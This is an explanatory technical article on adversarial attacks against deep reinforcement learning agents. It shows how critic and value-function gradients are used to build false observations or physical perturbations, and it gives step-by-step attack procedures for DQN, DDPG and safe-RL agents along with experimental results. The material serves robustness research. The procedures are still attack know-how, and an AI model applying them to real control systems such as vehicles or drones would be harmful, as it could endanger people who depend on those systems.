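# Value-Function Gradients as a Guide to Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

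## Policies, value functions and the two ways to perturb a state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, makes a series of decisions and learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns using one or more neural networks. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, make simulated robots walk and drive cars. They have also found that a small, deliberate change to an agent's observations or environment, called an adversarial attack, can severely reduce its performance.

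Many of these agents learn both a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which estimates future reward. The gradient of the value function gives the direction in which a small change to the state would lower that estimate fastest, and an attacker can follow it. How well this works depends a good deal on what the value function measures and what the attacker can change.

### Rewards, policies and values

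*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2016) describes the standard setting. At each time step, the agent receives a state s, which describes its situation, and picks an action a. The environment then gives it a numerical reward and the next state. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network, which may output a single action or a probability for each one. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later.

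The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return when the agent first takes action a in state s, even if its policy would choose another, and then follows the policy.

An agent moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a goal beyond C. The step from C onto the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. If the policy always moves right and γ is 0.9, then V(C) = 10, V(B) = 9 and V(A) = 8.1. If the agent in B steps left once before resuming its policy, it reaches A with no reward, so Q(B, left) = 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, compared with Q(B, right) = 9. The mistake lowers the return by 1.71. Each value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and learning algorithms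 train their value networks to satisfy it.

Algorithms differ in which of these functions they learn. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN (deep Q-network), a single network that reads the last four screens of a video game and outputs a Q value for each available action. The agent takes the action with the largest value. This works for a joystick with at most 18 moves, but for a motor whose torque can take any value in a range, the agent would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) therefore proposed DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains an actor network to output the action and a critic network to estimate Q(s,a). A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016,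 and PPO (proximal policy optimization), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), also have an actor and a critic, but their critics estimate V(s) and don't take an action as input.

An attacker with a critic for Q(s,a) can hold the state fixed and look for a worse action. A critic for V(s) can't be used this way because it evaluates only states. Both critics are by-products of training, since the finished agent uses only the actor to choose actions. Their values are also only estimates. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their critics' predictions with the returns from test episodes and found that the two agreed in simple tasks but less well in harder ones.

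### Gradients taken at the input

Training a network involves differentiating an error with respect to the network's weights and then adjusting them. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the output with respect to the input. The resulting gradient has one entry for each input number, giving the rate at which the output changes as that number increases. Backpropagation, which is also used for training, computes this gradient in one pass.

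The gradient gives the attacker a direction, and the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change. That size is measured by a norm, a rule for assigning a size to a list of numbers. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input, ignoring sign, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length. If an attacker shifts one sensor reading by 0.03 and another by −0.04, the perturbation has an L-infinity size of 0.04 and an L2 size of 0.05. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every input by the full ε at once, whereas under an L2 budget a larger change to one input leaves less for the others.

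Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Let J be the cost that the network had to minimise in training, x the input, y the correct answer and θ the weights. The perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

so every input number moves by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

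Their argument for why this should do so much harm starts from a linear function, a weighted sum of n inputs. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up and the output shifts by ε · n · m, where m is the average size of a weight. DQN's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, so with ε at 0.001, a linear function of that many inputs would shift by about 28m. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the effects would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would then be ε · √n · m, or about 0.17m, which is 168 times smaller.

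Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method to agents. A policy has no correct answer y, so they treated the policy's preferred action as correct and perturbed the input to make that action less likely. For DQN, they first converted the Q values into probabilities, because a rule that always picks the maximum has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. On four Atari games, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 in many cases cut the agents' score by half or more, although the altered image is identical to the original when stored in 8 bits. They also tried an L2 version, which steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Its budget for d inputs was ε√d, the Euclidean length of a perturbation that changes every input by ε, which makes it comparable to the L-infinity budget. A critic attack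 uses the same calculation but replaces J with the critic's output.

The method's success does not prove the linear argument, and a test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts it. The networks it examines are piecewise linear, so the input space divides into regions within which the output is exactly linear. Original inputs and their fast-gradient-sign counterparts lay in different regions, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. A gradient computed at the original input can therefore become inaccurate before the perturbation reaches its full size.

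Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls the result back inside the budget. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each number to within ε of its original value; for an L2 budget, it shortens the whole perturbation to length ε. An attacker who wants to lower a value, as with a critic, subtracts the step instead of adding it.

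Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, though the peaks it reached were far apart. This is good evidence that the starting point has little effect on the final loss for the models they tested, which were classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. However, the result concerns only how well the search maximises its objective. If that objective comes from a misleading critic, even a thorough search will return a misleading answer.

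### False readings and new walls

An observation perturbation changes the agent's information about the state, while a physical perturbation changes the environment or the true state itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. A small error in the reading is an observation perturbation, and it may cause the car to steer into a wall that it would otherwise have avoided. Building a new wall across the route would be a physical perturbation.

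For the false reading, Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the setting of states, actions and rewards described above, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. To this they add an adversary, a function v that replaces the true state s with an altered observation v(s) (the small v has nothing to do with the value function V). The altered observation must come from a permitted set B(s) of states near s; in their experiments this is everything within an L-infinity distance ε. The agent picks its action from π(a | v(s)), and the environment then moves on from the true s. The value of the policy under attack, written Ṽ, satisfies

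Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | v(s)) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ],

where p gives the probability of each next state s′ and R gives the reward. The altered observation appears in one place only, inside the policy. An observation perturbation therefore does harm only by changing actions.

In the corridor, no false position reading affects the policy that always moves right. A wall between C and the goal reduces that policy's return to zero from every cell, even though the agent takes the same actions as before.

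In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every random one, but this can fail when an adversary alters the observations. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which false observations reduce the ordinary optimal policy to zero reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns reward because it ignores the observations. They use the example to prove that in some cases no single policy is best in every state. They also bound the loss that the most damaging adversary permitted by B(s) can cause. The loss is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the policy's action probabilities before and after a permitted perturbation. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ at 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no loss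 can exceed 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01.

Physical perturbations need a different model, the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the true state and the environment picks the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for changes in properties such as mass or length. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), also distinguishes manipulating observations from manipulating the environment, though much of the environment manipulation it reviews happens during training. A wall added after training tests a finished policy instead. The two kinds of perturbation can overlap. If the agent's input includes a map, a new wall appears on it, and the agent may steer around the wall.

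### What the attacker knows and what counts as damage

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can differentiate the network. An attack that follows a critic also needs the critic's weights, which are unavailable if the developer releases only the actor. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. Huang and colleagues study two versions, one in which the attacker knows the training environment, algorithm and architecture but not the network's random initialisation, and one in which the attacker does not know the algorithm either. In both, the attacker trains a surrogate, computes the perturbation on it and hopes it transfers to the victim. Other black-box attackers have no surrogate and can only query the victim with chosen inputs and observe its outputs.

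An attack damages a classifier's output when it causes a wrong label. A changed action is weaker evidence of damage to an agent, because many single mistakes barely reduce return, as with the step left from B. Experiments usually measure damage as lost return, averaged over whole episodes. Huang and colleagues, for example, average the undiscounted score over ten runs. Some experiments instead count how often the agent fails to reach its goal or violates a safety condition, such as keeping clear of walls. These measures can give different results. A car that crawls loses return without hitting anything, and if the reward hardly penalises collisions, a car can scrape along a wall and lose little return. Because a value function predicts return, its gradient reflects safety only to the extent that the reward does.

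The loss caused by an attack should be compared with the loss caused by random noise of the same size, because some policies are so brittle that almost any disturbance hurts them. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, random perturbations lowered a PPO agent's average return from 3,168 to 2,915 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and from 4,620 to 4,480 on Walker2d, a two-legged one. On Humanoid the average rose from 5,271 to 5,648, well within the spread between episodes. An attack that lowers the return on Hopper to 2,900 has therefore done no more than noise does. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58 per cent of the Euclidean length of a fast-gradient-sign perturbation, so randomly adding or subtracting the full ε is a fairer comparison.

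Training with random noise also protects a classifier less well than training on the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary digit classifier got 89.4 per cent of fast-gradient-sign images wrong. Training with random noise under the same size limit left the error at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise, while training on the attack reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

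## Why the gradient of a value function can point to damage

A push that shifts a robot changes its true state from s to s + d. The agent then keeps following its policy, so its expected return is V(s + d) and the damage is V(s) − V(s + d). An attacker could search all permitted values of d for the most damaging one. When d is small, V is nearly linear around s, so the attacker can use a single gradient instead of searching.

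### Moving the true state

The first-order approximation of V around s is

V(s + d) ≈ V(s) + ∇V(s) · d,

where the dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of d and adds up the results. The attacker wants this sum to be as negative as the budget ε allows.

Under an L2 budget the length of d is limited, and the dot product is lowest when d points directly against the gradient:

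d = −ε ∇V(s) / ‖∇V(s)‖₂, with a predicted loss of ε ‖∇V(s)‖₂.

Under an L-infinity budget the attacker can set each entry of d separately, so every entry goes to its limit, with the sign opposite to that of the gradient:

d = −ε sign(∇V(s)), with a predicted loss of ε ‖∇V(s)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. If the gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1, the L2 move is (−0.06, −0.08) and should cost 0.5, while the L-infinity move is (−0.1, −0.1) and should cost 0.7.

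*Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) states the L2 formula as a theorem for machines that move in continuous time, where the disturbance adds to the state's rate of change. The formula is exact in this setting because the higher-order terms vanish as the time step shrinks to zero. The paper also shows that the optimal policy pushes the state up the value gradient, as far as the action cost allows, so the agent and the attacker push in opposite directions along the same gradient. If the attacker can change only some other quantity, such as the mass of a pendulum, the attacker applies the chain rule and multiplies ∇V by the transposed derivative of the motion with respect to that quantity.

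Lutter and colleagues used such disturbances to train controllers that swing up a pendulum. Training succeeded when the states came from the full range of positions and speeds. When the states came from the controller's own attempts, the same disturbances stopped it from learning the task until the researchers tightened the limits on them. The disturbances did harm, but this result does not separate the effect of their direction from the effect of their size.

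A single ε makes sense only if the entries of the state have comparable units. Under a plain L2 budget, measuring distance in kilometres instead of metres would change the direction of the attack. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their robot experiments by normalising the state first. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each entry its own limit κᵢ. For a delivery drone, these limits include 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 metres per second for speed and 5 degrees for heading. The attack moves each entry by κᵢ against the sign of its gradient, and the predicted loss is the sum of κᵢ |∂V/∂sᵢ|.

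The approximation gets worse as the value function becomes more curved. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, Zongo and colleagues prove that the predicted minimum is wrong by at most (L/2) ‖κ‖₂². If all n entries have the same limit ε, this bound is Lnε²/2. Halving the budget halves the predicted loss but cuts the error bound to a quarter, so the linear term dominates for a small enough budget, provided the gradient is not zero.

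Many critics are piecewise linear, and their gradients jump at the boundaries between linear regions, so no finite L exists there. For these critics, Zongo and colleagues replace the bound with G ‖κ‖₂, where G is the largest change in the gradient anywhere in the permitted set. If the whole set lies inside one linear region, G is zero and the formula gives the critic's exact minimum over the set.

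V is also accurate only if nobody interferes after the first push. In *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021) define a value function for repeated interference, in which each next state is replaced by the worst state within ε of it. They reason that a change in friction or mass affects an agent only through the states it reaches afterwards. This model matches a robust Markov decision process when transitions are deterministic and the limit is a distance between next states, but not in general. To avoid searching for the worst state at every training step, they approximate its effect with a penalty based on the value gradient.

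### Why an obstacle goes across the slope

An obstacle leaves the agent where it is and changes where its actions lead, so the formula for d does not apply. In the three-cell corridor, V(B) is 9 and V(C) is 10. Suppose an obstacle blocks the step from B to C for one time step. The agent stays in B, and its return falls from γV(C) = 9 to γV(B) = 8.1. The loss is

γ [V(C) − V(B)] = 0.9,

which is proportional to the rise in value that the blocked step would have brought. An attacker therefore moves a state down the slope but places an obstacle across the way up, where the rise is steepest.

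A permanent wall also changes the value function. In the corridor, the return from B would fall to zero, a loss of 9 instead of 0.9. On an open map, the agent might walk around the wall and lose almost nothing. The slope therefore suggests where a permanent obstacle might do damage, but it does not give the size of the loss.

### What a false observation should minimise

When the true state is s₀ and the agent receives a false observation s′, an attacker with a critic could minimise any of these quantities:

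- V(s′), the value of the state that the agent appears to be in
- Q(s′, π(s′)), the value of the agent's action in that apparent state
- Q(s₀, π(s′)), the value of the same action in the true state

For a deterministic policy, V(s′) and Q(s′, π(s′)) are equal by definition, although separately trained networks may give slightly different values. Both give the expected return of an agent that really is in s′. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the next state still follows from the true state, so the value under attack is not V(s′). If the observations are correct again from the next step onwards, the agent's expected return is exactly Q(s₀, π(s′)), which is V(s₀) − Q(s₀, π(s′)) lower than without the attack.

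The chain rule shows where the objectives part. Let J be the policy's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each entry of the action changes with each entry of the observation. With a = π(s′),

gradient of Q(s₀, π(s′)) = Jᵀ ∇ₐQ(s₀, a),

gradient of Q(s′, π(s′)) = ∇ₛQ(s′, a) + Jᵀ ∇ₐQ(s′, a).

The additional term ∇ₛQ measures how the value changes when the state changes slightly and the action stays the same. A false observation does not change the state the agent is in, so the attack cannot cause the harm this term describes.

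*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) included the term in an early critic attack on DDPG. The attack computed the full gradient of Q(s, π(s)), tried random step lengths along it and kept the candidate observation whose action had the lowest Q value in the true state. It therefore ranked the candidates correctly but searched for them along an incorrect direction. The ranking could reject a harmless candidate in favor of a damaging one, but it couldn't help if every candidate along the line was harmless. Zhang and colleagues called the additional term a "glitch" and found that the attack was more successful with the true state fixed.

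PPO's critic estimates only V, so Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO by minimising V(s′), though they noted that this does not correctly represent a false observation. Liu and colleagues instead trained separate Q critics for their PPO agents and differentiated through both the critic and the policy.

The mismatch persists in recent work. Zongo and colleagues choose false GPS readings by minimising V at the false state, but their bound on the resulting loss uses Q at the true state. The false readings still did damage in their traffic simulation, which counts a near mid-air collision when two drones come within 100 metres of each other. An ordinary policy had almost none while the attacker corrupted up to about 25 per cent of observations, but about 18 per episode at 95 per cent. One plausible reason is that a low-value observation shows other aircraft dangerously close, and the policy changes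 speed in response. However, the experiments include no random errors of the same size, and errors of up to 60 metres in almost any direction might cause near mid-air collisions.

Q(s₀, π(s′)) covers one false observation, but the same quantity also accounts for a sustained attack. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the value under attack, Ṽ, from the ordinary one gives

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

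where sₜ are the true states that the attacked agent visits and aₜ the actions it takes there. The total loss is a discounted sum of one-step losses, each measured at the true state. Maximising every one-step loss separately need not maximise the sum, because each action also determines which states come next.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive a related bound from the states the agent visits without an attack. The bound is the average one-step loss in those states divided by 1 − γ, plus a penalty for the change in the policy's action probabilities. The penalty is needed because the attacked agent reaches other states. They also correct the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound on the total loss to 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, which raises the constant by only about 1 per cent when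 γ is 0.99.

### A one-step example

Suppose the state consists of two numbers, u and w. The agent chooses a number a, receives the reward 10 − 3u − (a − w)², and the episode ends. The agent cannot influence u, and it does best by matching a to w. Under the policy a = w, the value function is V = 10 − 3u, and its gradient with respect to (u, w) is (−3, 0).

This gradient is correct for a physical perturbation. Raising the true u by 0.5 lowers the value by 1.5, the amount calculated from the gradient, because V has no curvature. Moving the true w does not change the value, because the agent observes the new target and follows it.

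The same gradient is useless for perturbing observations. Raising only the observed u by 0.5 has no effect, because the policy ignores u. Shifting the observed w by 0.5 in either direction makes the agent miss the target by 0.5, which lowers the reward by 0.25. An attacker who minimises V(s′) or Q(s′, π(s′)) follows (−3, 0) and so does no damage, because this changes only u.

Writing w′ for the observed target, the correct objective is

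Q(s₀, π(s′)) = 10 − 3u − (w′ − w)².

The gradient of the correct objective with respect to the observed u and w is (0, −2(w′ − w)). Before the attack, w′ equals w, so the gradient is (0, 0) and gives no direction either, although a harmful perturbation exists.

Now suppose that training was imperfect and the policy is a = w + 0.2. The gradient of V is still (−3, 0). The gradient of Q(s₀, π(s′)) with respect to the observed w is now −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, so the attacker should raise w. Raising it by 0.5 makes the agent miss by 0.7 and reduces Q by 0.7² − 0.2² = 0.45, while lowering it by 0.5 reduces Q by only 0.05. The gradient gives the more damaging direction, but the linear estimate of the loss is only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Curvature accounts for the other 0.25, which equals the maximum error Lε²/2 when L is 2.

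| Change of 0.5 | Loss with a = w | Loss with a = w + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True u raised | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| True w raised or lowered | 0 | 0 |
| Observed u raised | 0 | 0 |
| Observed w raised | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Observed w lowered | 0.25 | 0.05 |

### When the policy already takes the best action

The zero gradient in the example is a general problem. If Q is smooth and the best action lies inside the permitted range, ∇ₐQ is zero at that action. The gradient Jᵀ ∇ₐQ is then zero too, however strongly the policy responds to the observation. DDPG trains its actor to choose actions with higher Q values, so the starting gradient becomes less useful to the attacker as the actor gets better at this.

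The loss then depends on curvature alone. For a small perturbation d it is approximately

½ (Jd)ᵀ H (Jd),

where Jd is the resulting change in the action and H is minus the matrix of second derivatives of Q with respect to the action. In the example H is 2 and Jd is 0.5, which gives 0.25. Doubling the perturbation quadruples the loss, and reversing its sign makes no difference at this order. A policy at its optimum is therefore harder to hurt with very small perturbations, but it is not immune to larger ones.

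At the same point, the gradient of Q(s′, π(s′)) does not vanish. Its action term is zero, leaving only ∇ₛQ, which measures the effect of changing the true state, something a false observation cannot do. The gradient therefore gives the attacker a definite direction but no information about the damage. A perturbation in that direction may still hurt the agent if the policy happens to respond to the same inputs.

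An attacker can avoid the zero gradient by starting from a random point inside the budget. In the example, an observed w that is already 0.01 too high gives a gradient of −0.02. A step against this gradient increases the error, and further steps move the observation to the edge of the budget. A single fast-gradient-sign step from the true observation does not move it at all, because the sign of zero is zero. With a learned critic, the gradient's entries will rarely be exactly zero, but their signs may come from small errors in the network, and the sign function turns even a tiny entry into a full step. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they maximised the change in the policy's action, because the gradient of that objective is also zero at the true observation. They solved it by adding random noise to the gradient steps.

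The gradient ∇ₐQ can be non-zero even at the best available action, for example when a motor is already at full torque but Q would rise with more. However, if the network squashes its output to fit the permitted range, the Jacobian may be close to zero there instead. For a policy that chooses at random, the objective is the average of Q(s₀, a) weighted by the probabilities π(a | s′), and its gradient is usually non-zero as long as a change in the observation can shift probability towards a worse action. If the corridor agent chose at random in B for one step, each 0.01 of probability moved from right to left would lower this average by 0.0171.

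### What the critic and the policy must provide

A gradient is therefore informative only if it is taken from the right objective, the curvature is small over the size of the perturbation, and the critic's slope is accurate. If the attack falsifies the observation, the policy's action must also respond to the input.

A critic can estimate values accurately and still get their slope wrong. If a critic in the example had an error of 0.01 sin(1000u), its estimate would never be off by more than 0.01, but its slope in u would be off by as much as 10, enough to reverse the true slope of −3. Critics learn from errors in value, not slope, so training may leave such ripples in place. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in the action input, where the gradient gives a bad direction if a tiny change in the action sharply lowers the critic's estimate but not the true return. An attack through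 Q(s₀, π(s′)) is particularly exposed because it needs estimates for actions that the agent seldom takes in s₀ and that are therefore rare in the training data. In experiments, poor critics have made some attacks weaker than random noise.

Liu and colleagues give a bound that shows the role of the policy. They study agents that must limit a cost, such as the cost of crossing a safety boundary, as well as earn reward. Suppose the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at two observations is at most L times the distance between the observations. One false observation within ε then raises the expected discounted cost by at most

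2Lε [ pC + γC/(1 − γ) ],

where C is the largest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. If the policy takes the same action whatever it observes, L is zero and no false observation can do harm.

A constant policy is thus a simple test for any proposed attack on observations, since the correct gradient must be zero. The gradient of Q(s₀, π(s′)) passes because it contains the policy's Jacobian, which is zero for a constant policy. The gradient of V(s′) fails, and so does the formula Lutter and colleagues give for observation disturbances. Their formula contains the value gradient and the derivatives of the machine's motion but not the policy's Jacobian. They model the disturbance by shifting the state inside the equations of motion, so it is closer to a physical perturbation than to a false reading.

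## Attacks that follow the critic's gradient through the observation

The attack by Huang and colleagues makes an agent's preferred action less likely, regardless of how bad the replacement is. A critic can estimate how bad it is. In 2017, Pattanaik and colleagues published attacks that use the agent's own Q values to choose a wrong action to target and to check whether a false observation would cause harm.

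### Aiming for the worst action

Pattanaik and colleagues define an adversarial attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action, the one with the lowest Q value in the true state. Attacks on classifiers usually have no such target, because any wrong label counts as a success. The definition assumes that the Q values are nearly correct. Enough training guarantees this for an agent that stores its Q values in a table, but there is no general proof for neural networks.

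Their simplest attack uses no gradient. At each time step, the attacker does the following:

1. Add random noise, within the budget, to the true observation.
2. Compute the action that the agent would take on receiving the noisy observation.
3. Look up that action's Q value in the true state.
4. Repeat these steps a fixed number of times, then give the agent the noisy observation whose action had the lowest Q value.

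Against DDPG, the actor supplies the action in step 2 and the critic supplies the value in step 3. The attacker therefore scores each candidate by Q(s₀, π(s′)), which is the correct objective for a false observation.

The gradient attack replaces the random directions with a calculated one. Its first version is for double DQN. Like DQN, this algorithm trains with a second, slowly updated copy of its network, but it chooses the best next action with one copy and evaluates that action with the other, which makes it less likely to overestimate values. The attacker turns the Q values into probabilities with the softmax function,

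π(a | s′) = exp Q(s′, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s′, b),

and minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst action, a_w. This cross-entropy is just

J(s′) = −log π(a_w | s′),

so lowering it raises the probability of a_w. The direction of steepest descent is

−∇J = ∇Q(s′, a_w) − Σₐ π(a | s′) ∇Q(s′, a).

A small step in this direction raises the network's output for the worst action relative to the probability-weighted average of all its outputs. The attacker computes the gradient once, at the true observation, and scales it to a Euclidean length of 1. The attacker then tries several random step lengths along it and picks among the resulting candidates as in the sampling attack.

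Differentiating Q with respect to its state input is correct in this version because the Q network is also the policy, so a false observation changes the outputs that the agent compares. The worst action stays fixed because the attacker chose it at the true state. In DDPG the actor is a separate network, so the same kind of derivative includes an extra term, ∇ₛQ, which the attacker cannot exploit by falsifying the observation.

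Pattanaik and colleagues argue that their objective is better than that of Huang and colleagues, because making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. Suppose three actions have Q values of 10, 9 and 0. Their softmax probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. An attacker who lowers the first probability mostly raises the second. If the agent switches to the second action, it loses only 1 in value, whereas it would lose 10 by switching to the worst.

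However, targeting the worst action can also be a disadvantage. A small perturbation might reverse the gap of 1 but not the gap of 10. Since a DQN agent always takes the action with the largest output, raising the worst action's probability from 0.00003 to 0.1 does no harm if another action still has the largest output. The paper's theorem proves that minimising J maximises the probability of the worst action, but not that the resulting perturbation causes the largest loss of return within the budget.

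### Results on cart-pole and mountain car

Pattanaik and colleagues tested the discrete attacks on two small control tasks. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 for each time step the pole stays up. In mountain car, it drives a weak car up a hill and loses 1 per time step until it reaches the goal or 500 steps pass. They scaled the state to lie between 0 and 1 and limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They plotted the results as curves and gave no table of returns. The curves express the perturbation limit as a fraction of the largest possible state value and the reward as a fraction of the unattacked average.

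The comparison included a variant that took repeated gradient steps and used the final observation without checking any candidates. On both tasks the attacks came out in the same order:

- The gradient attack with checked candidates did the most damage.
- Random sampling with checked candidates came next.
- Repeated gradient steps without a check, and the method of Huang and colleagues, did less damage than random sampling.

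The result for random sampling suggests that checking candidates against the critic mattered at least as much as the gradient. This may be partly because the tasks have few inputs, with four state variables in cart-pole and two in mountain car. In the linear case, the gradient's advantage over a random direction is about √n for n inputs, which is 2 for cart-pole and 1.4 for mountain car, compared with 168 for DQN's screen images. With only two or four inputs, random samples also cover the permitted region well.

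The experiments do not show that aiming for the worst action is better than avoiding the best one. Cart-pole has only two actions, so lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other by the same amount. If the attacker uses the same network for both objectives, their gradients point in the same direction. The advantage over Huang and colleagues' method on that task must therefore have another cause, most likely the candidate check. Mountain car has three actions, so the choice of objective could matter there, but the experiment changed the objective and the check together.

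Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that used radial basis functions instead of a deep network. These agents compute Q values as a weighted sum of smooth bumps, each centred on a different point in the state space. They kept more of their reward under attack than the deep networks did. The proposed explanation is that the bumps interpolated smoothly, while the deep networks, built from piecewise linear units, changed more abruptly, so a small change in the state could flip the action.

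That is plausible, but the agents differed in other ways. The deep agents learned from stored past experience and used a second network that was updated more slowly, whereas radial-basis agents typically do neither. On mountain car, the radial-basis agent trained for 60,000 steps and the deep agent for 40,000. The relative scale also doesn't show whether the radial-basis agents had less reward to lose. The deep networks were small even for 2017, with three layers of 16 units for cart-pole, so the result is weak evidence of how larger networks would compare.

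### The corrected attack

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues corrected the DDPG attack by removing the term ∇ₛQ from its gradient. The corrected attack holds the critic's state input at the true state s₀ and lets the false observation s′ affect only the action. With an L-infinity budget ε, it runs as follows:

1. Set s′ = s₀.
2. Compute the policy's action π(s′).
3. Compute g = ∇Q(s₀, π(s′)) with respect to s′, by backpropagating from the critic's output to the action and then through the policy to the observation.
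4. Replace s′ with s′ − η · sign(g), where η is the step size.
5. Clip each entry of s′ to within ε of its value in s₀.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until K steps are complete, and give the agent the final s′.

The attacker repeats the whole procedure at every time step. The gradient at s₀ may be zero, so starting from a random point inside the budget sometimes works better than step 1.

The one-step example with the reward 10 − 3u − (a − w)² and the imperfect policy a = w + 0.2 shows the difference. Suppose the budget ε is 0.5, the step size η is 0.1 and the number of steps K is 5. The gradient with respect to the observed w is −0.4 at first, so the attacker raises the observed w by 0.1. At the next four steps the gradient is −0.6, −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2, so the observed w keeps rising until it reaches the edge of the budget, where the loss is 0.45. An attack that follows the original gradient, (−3,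 0), changes only the observed u, which the policy ignores.

Zhang and colleagues tested the critic attack on DDPG agents in five simulated robot tasks. They measured ε in standard deviations of each state entry, so an ε of 0.2 lets the attacker shift each entry by up to a fifth of its standard deviation. For each task, they trained 11 agents and reported the one with the median return under its most damaging attack. The table gives the mean return over 50 episodes, followed by the standard deviation.

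| Task | State entries | ε | Return without attack | Return under critic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | 1,487 ± 850 | 187 ± 157 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,302 ± 762 | 2,504 ± 1,207 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 0.3 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | −4.37 ± 1.54 | −24.35 ± 5.10 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 1,870 ± 1,418 | 1,301 ± 1,229 |

Under attack, Ant, a four-legged robot, lost 87 per cent of its return, and Hopper lost 24 per cent. Walker2d lost 30 per cent, but its returns vary so much between episodes that the drop is only about twice its standard error. The pendulum lost nothing, although an attack with the same budget later succeeded with a retrained critic. The budgets differ between tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the robots by robustness. Reacher, a robot arm, faced errors of up to one and a half standard deviations in every reading, which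 is not a small perturbation.

Other researchers had already adopted the gradient of Q by 2020, and Liu and colleagues applied the corrected form to agents with safety limits in 2022. However, Zongo and colleagues (2026) still differentiate V at the false state.

### When raising a value does the harm

Liu and colleagues studied safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of a separate safety cost below a limit κ. The attacker can therefore use two critics: Q_r, which predicts future reward, and Q_c, which predicts future cost. Each gives an attack that looks for a false observation s′ within the budget:

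- The maximum-cost attack maximises the average of Q_c(s₀, a) over the actions that the policy would choose on seeing s′.
- The maximum-reward attack maximises the average of Q_r(s₀, a) over the same actions.

The maximum-cost attack is the obvious choice. The maximum-reward attack can also do harm, even though training pursues the same goal, because the safety limit forces the agent to give up some reward. For example, a car with a speed limit could cover more ground by speeding.

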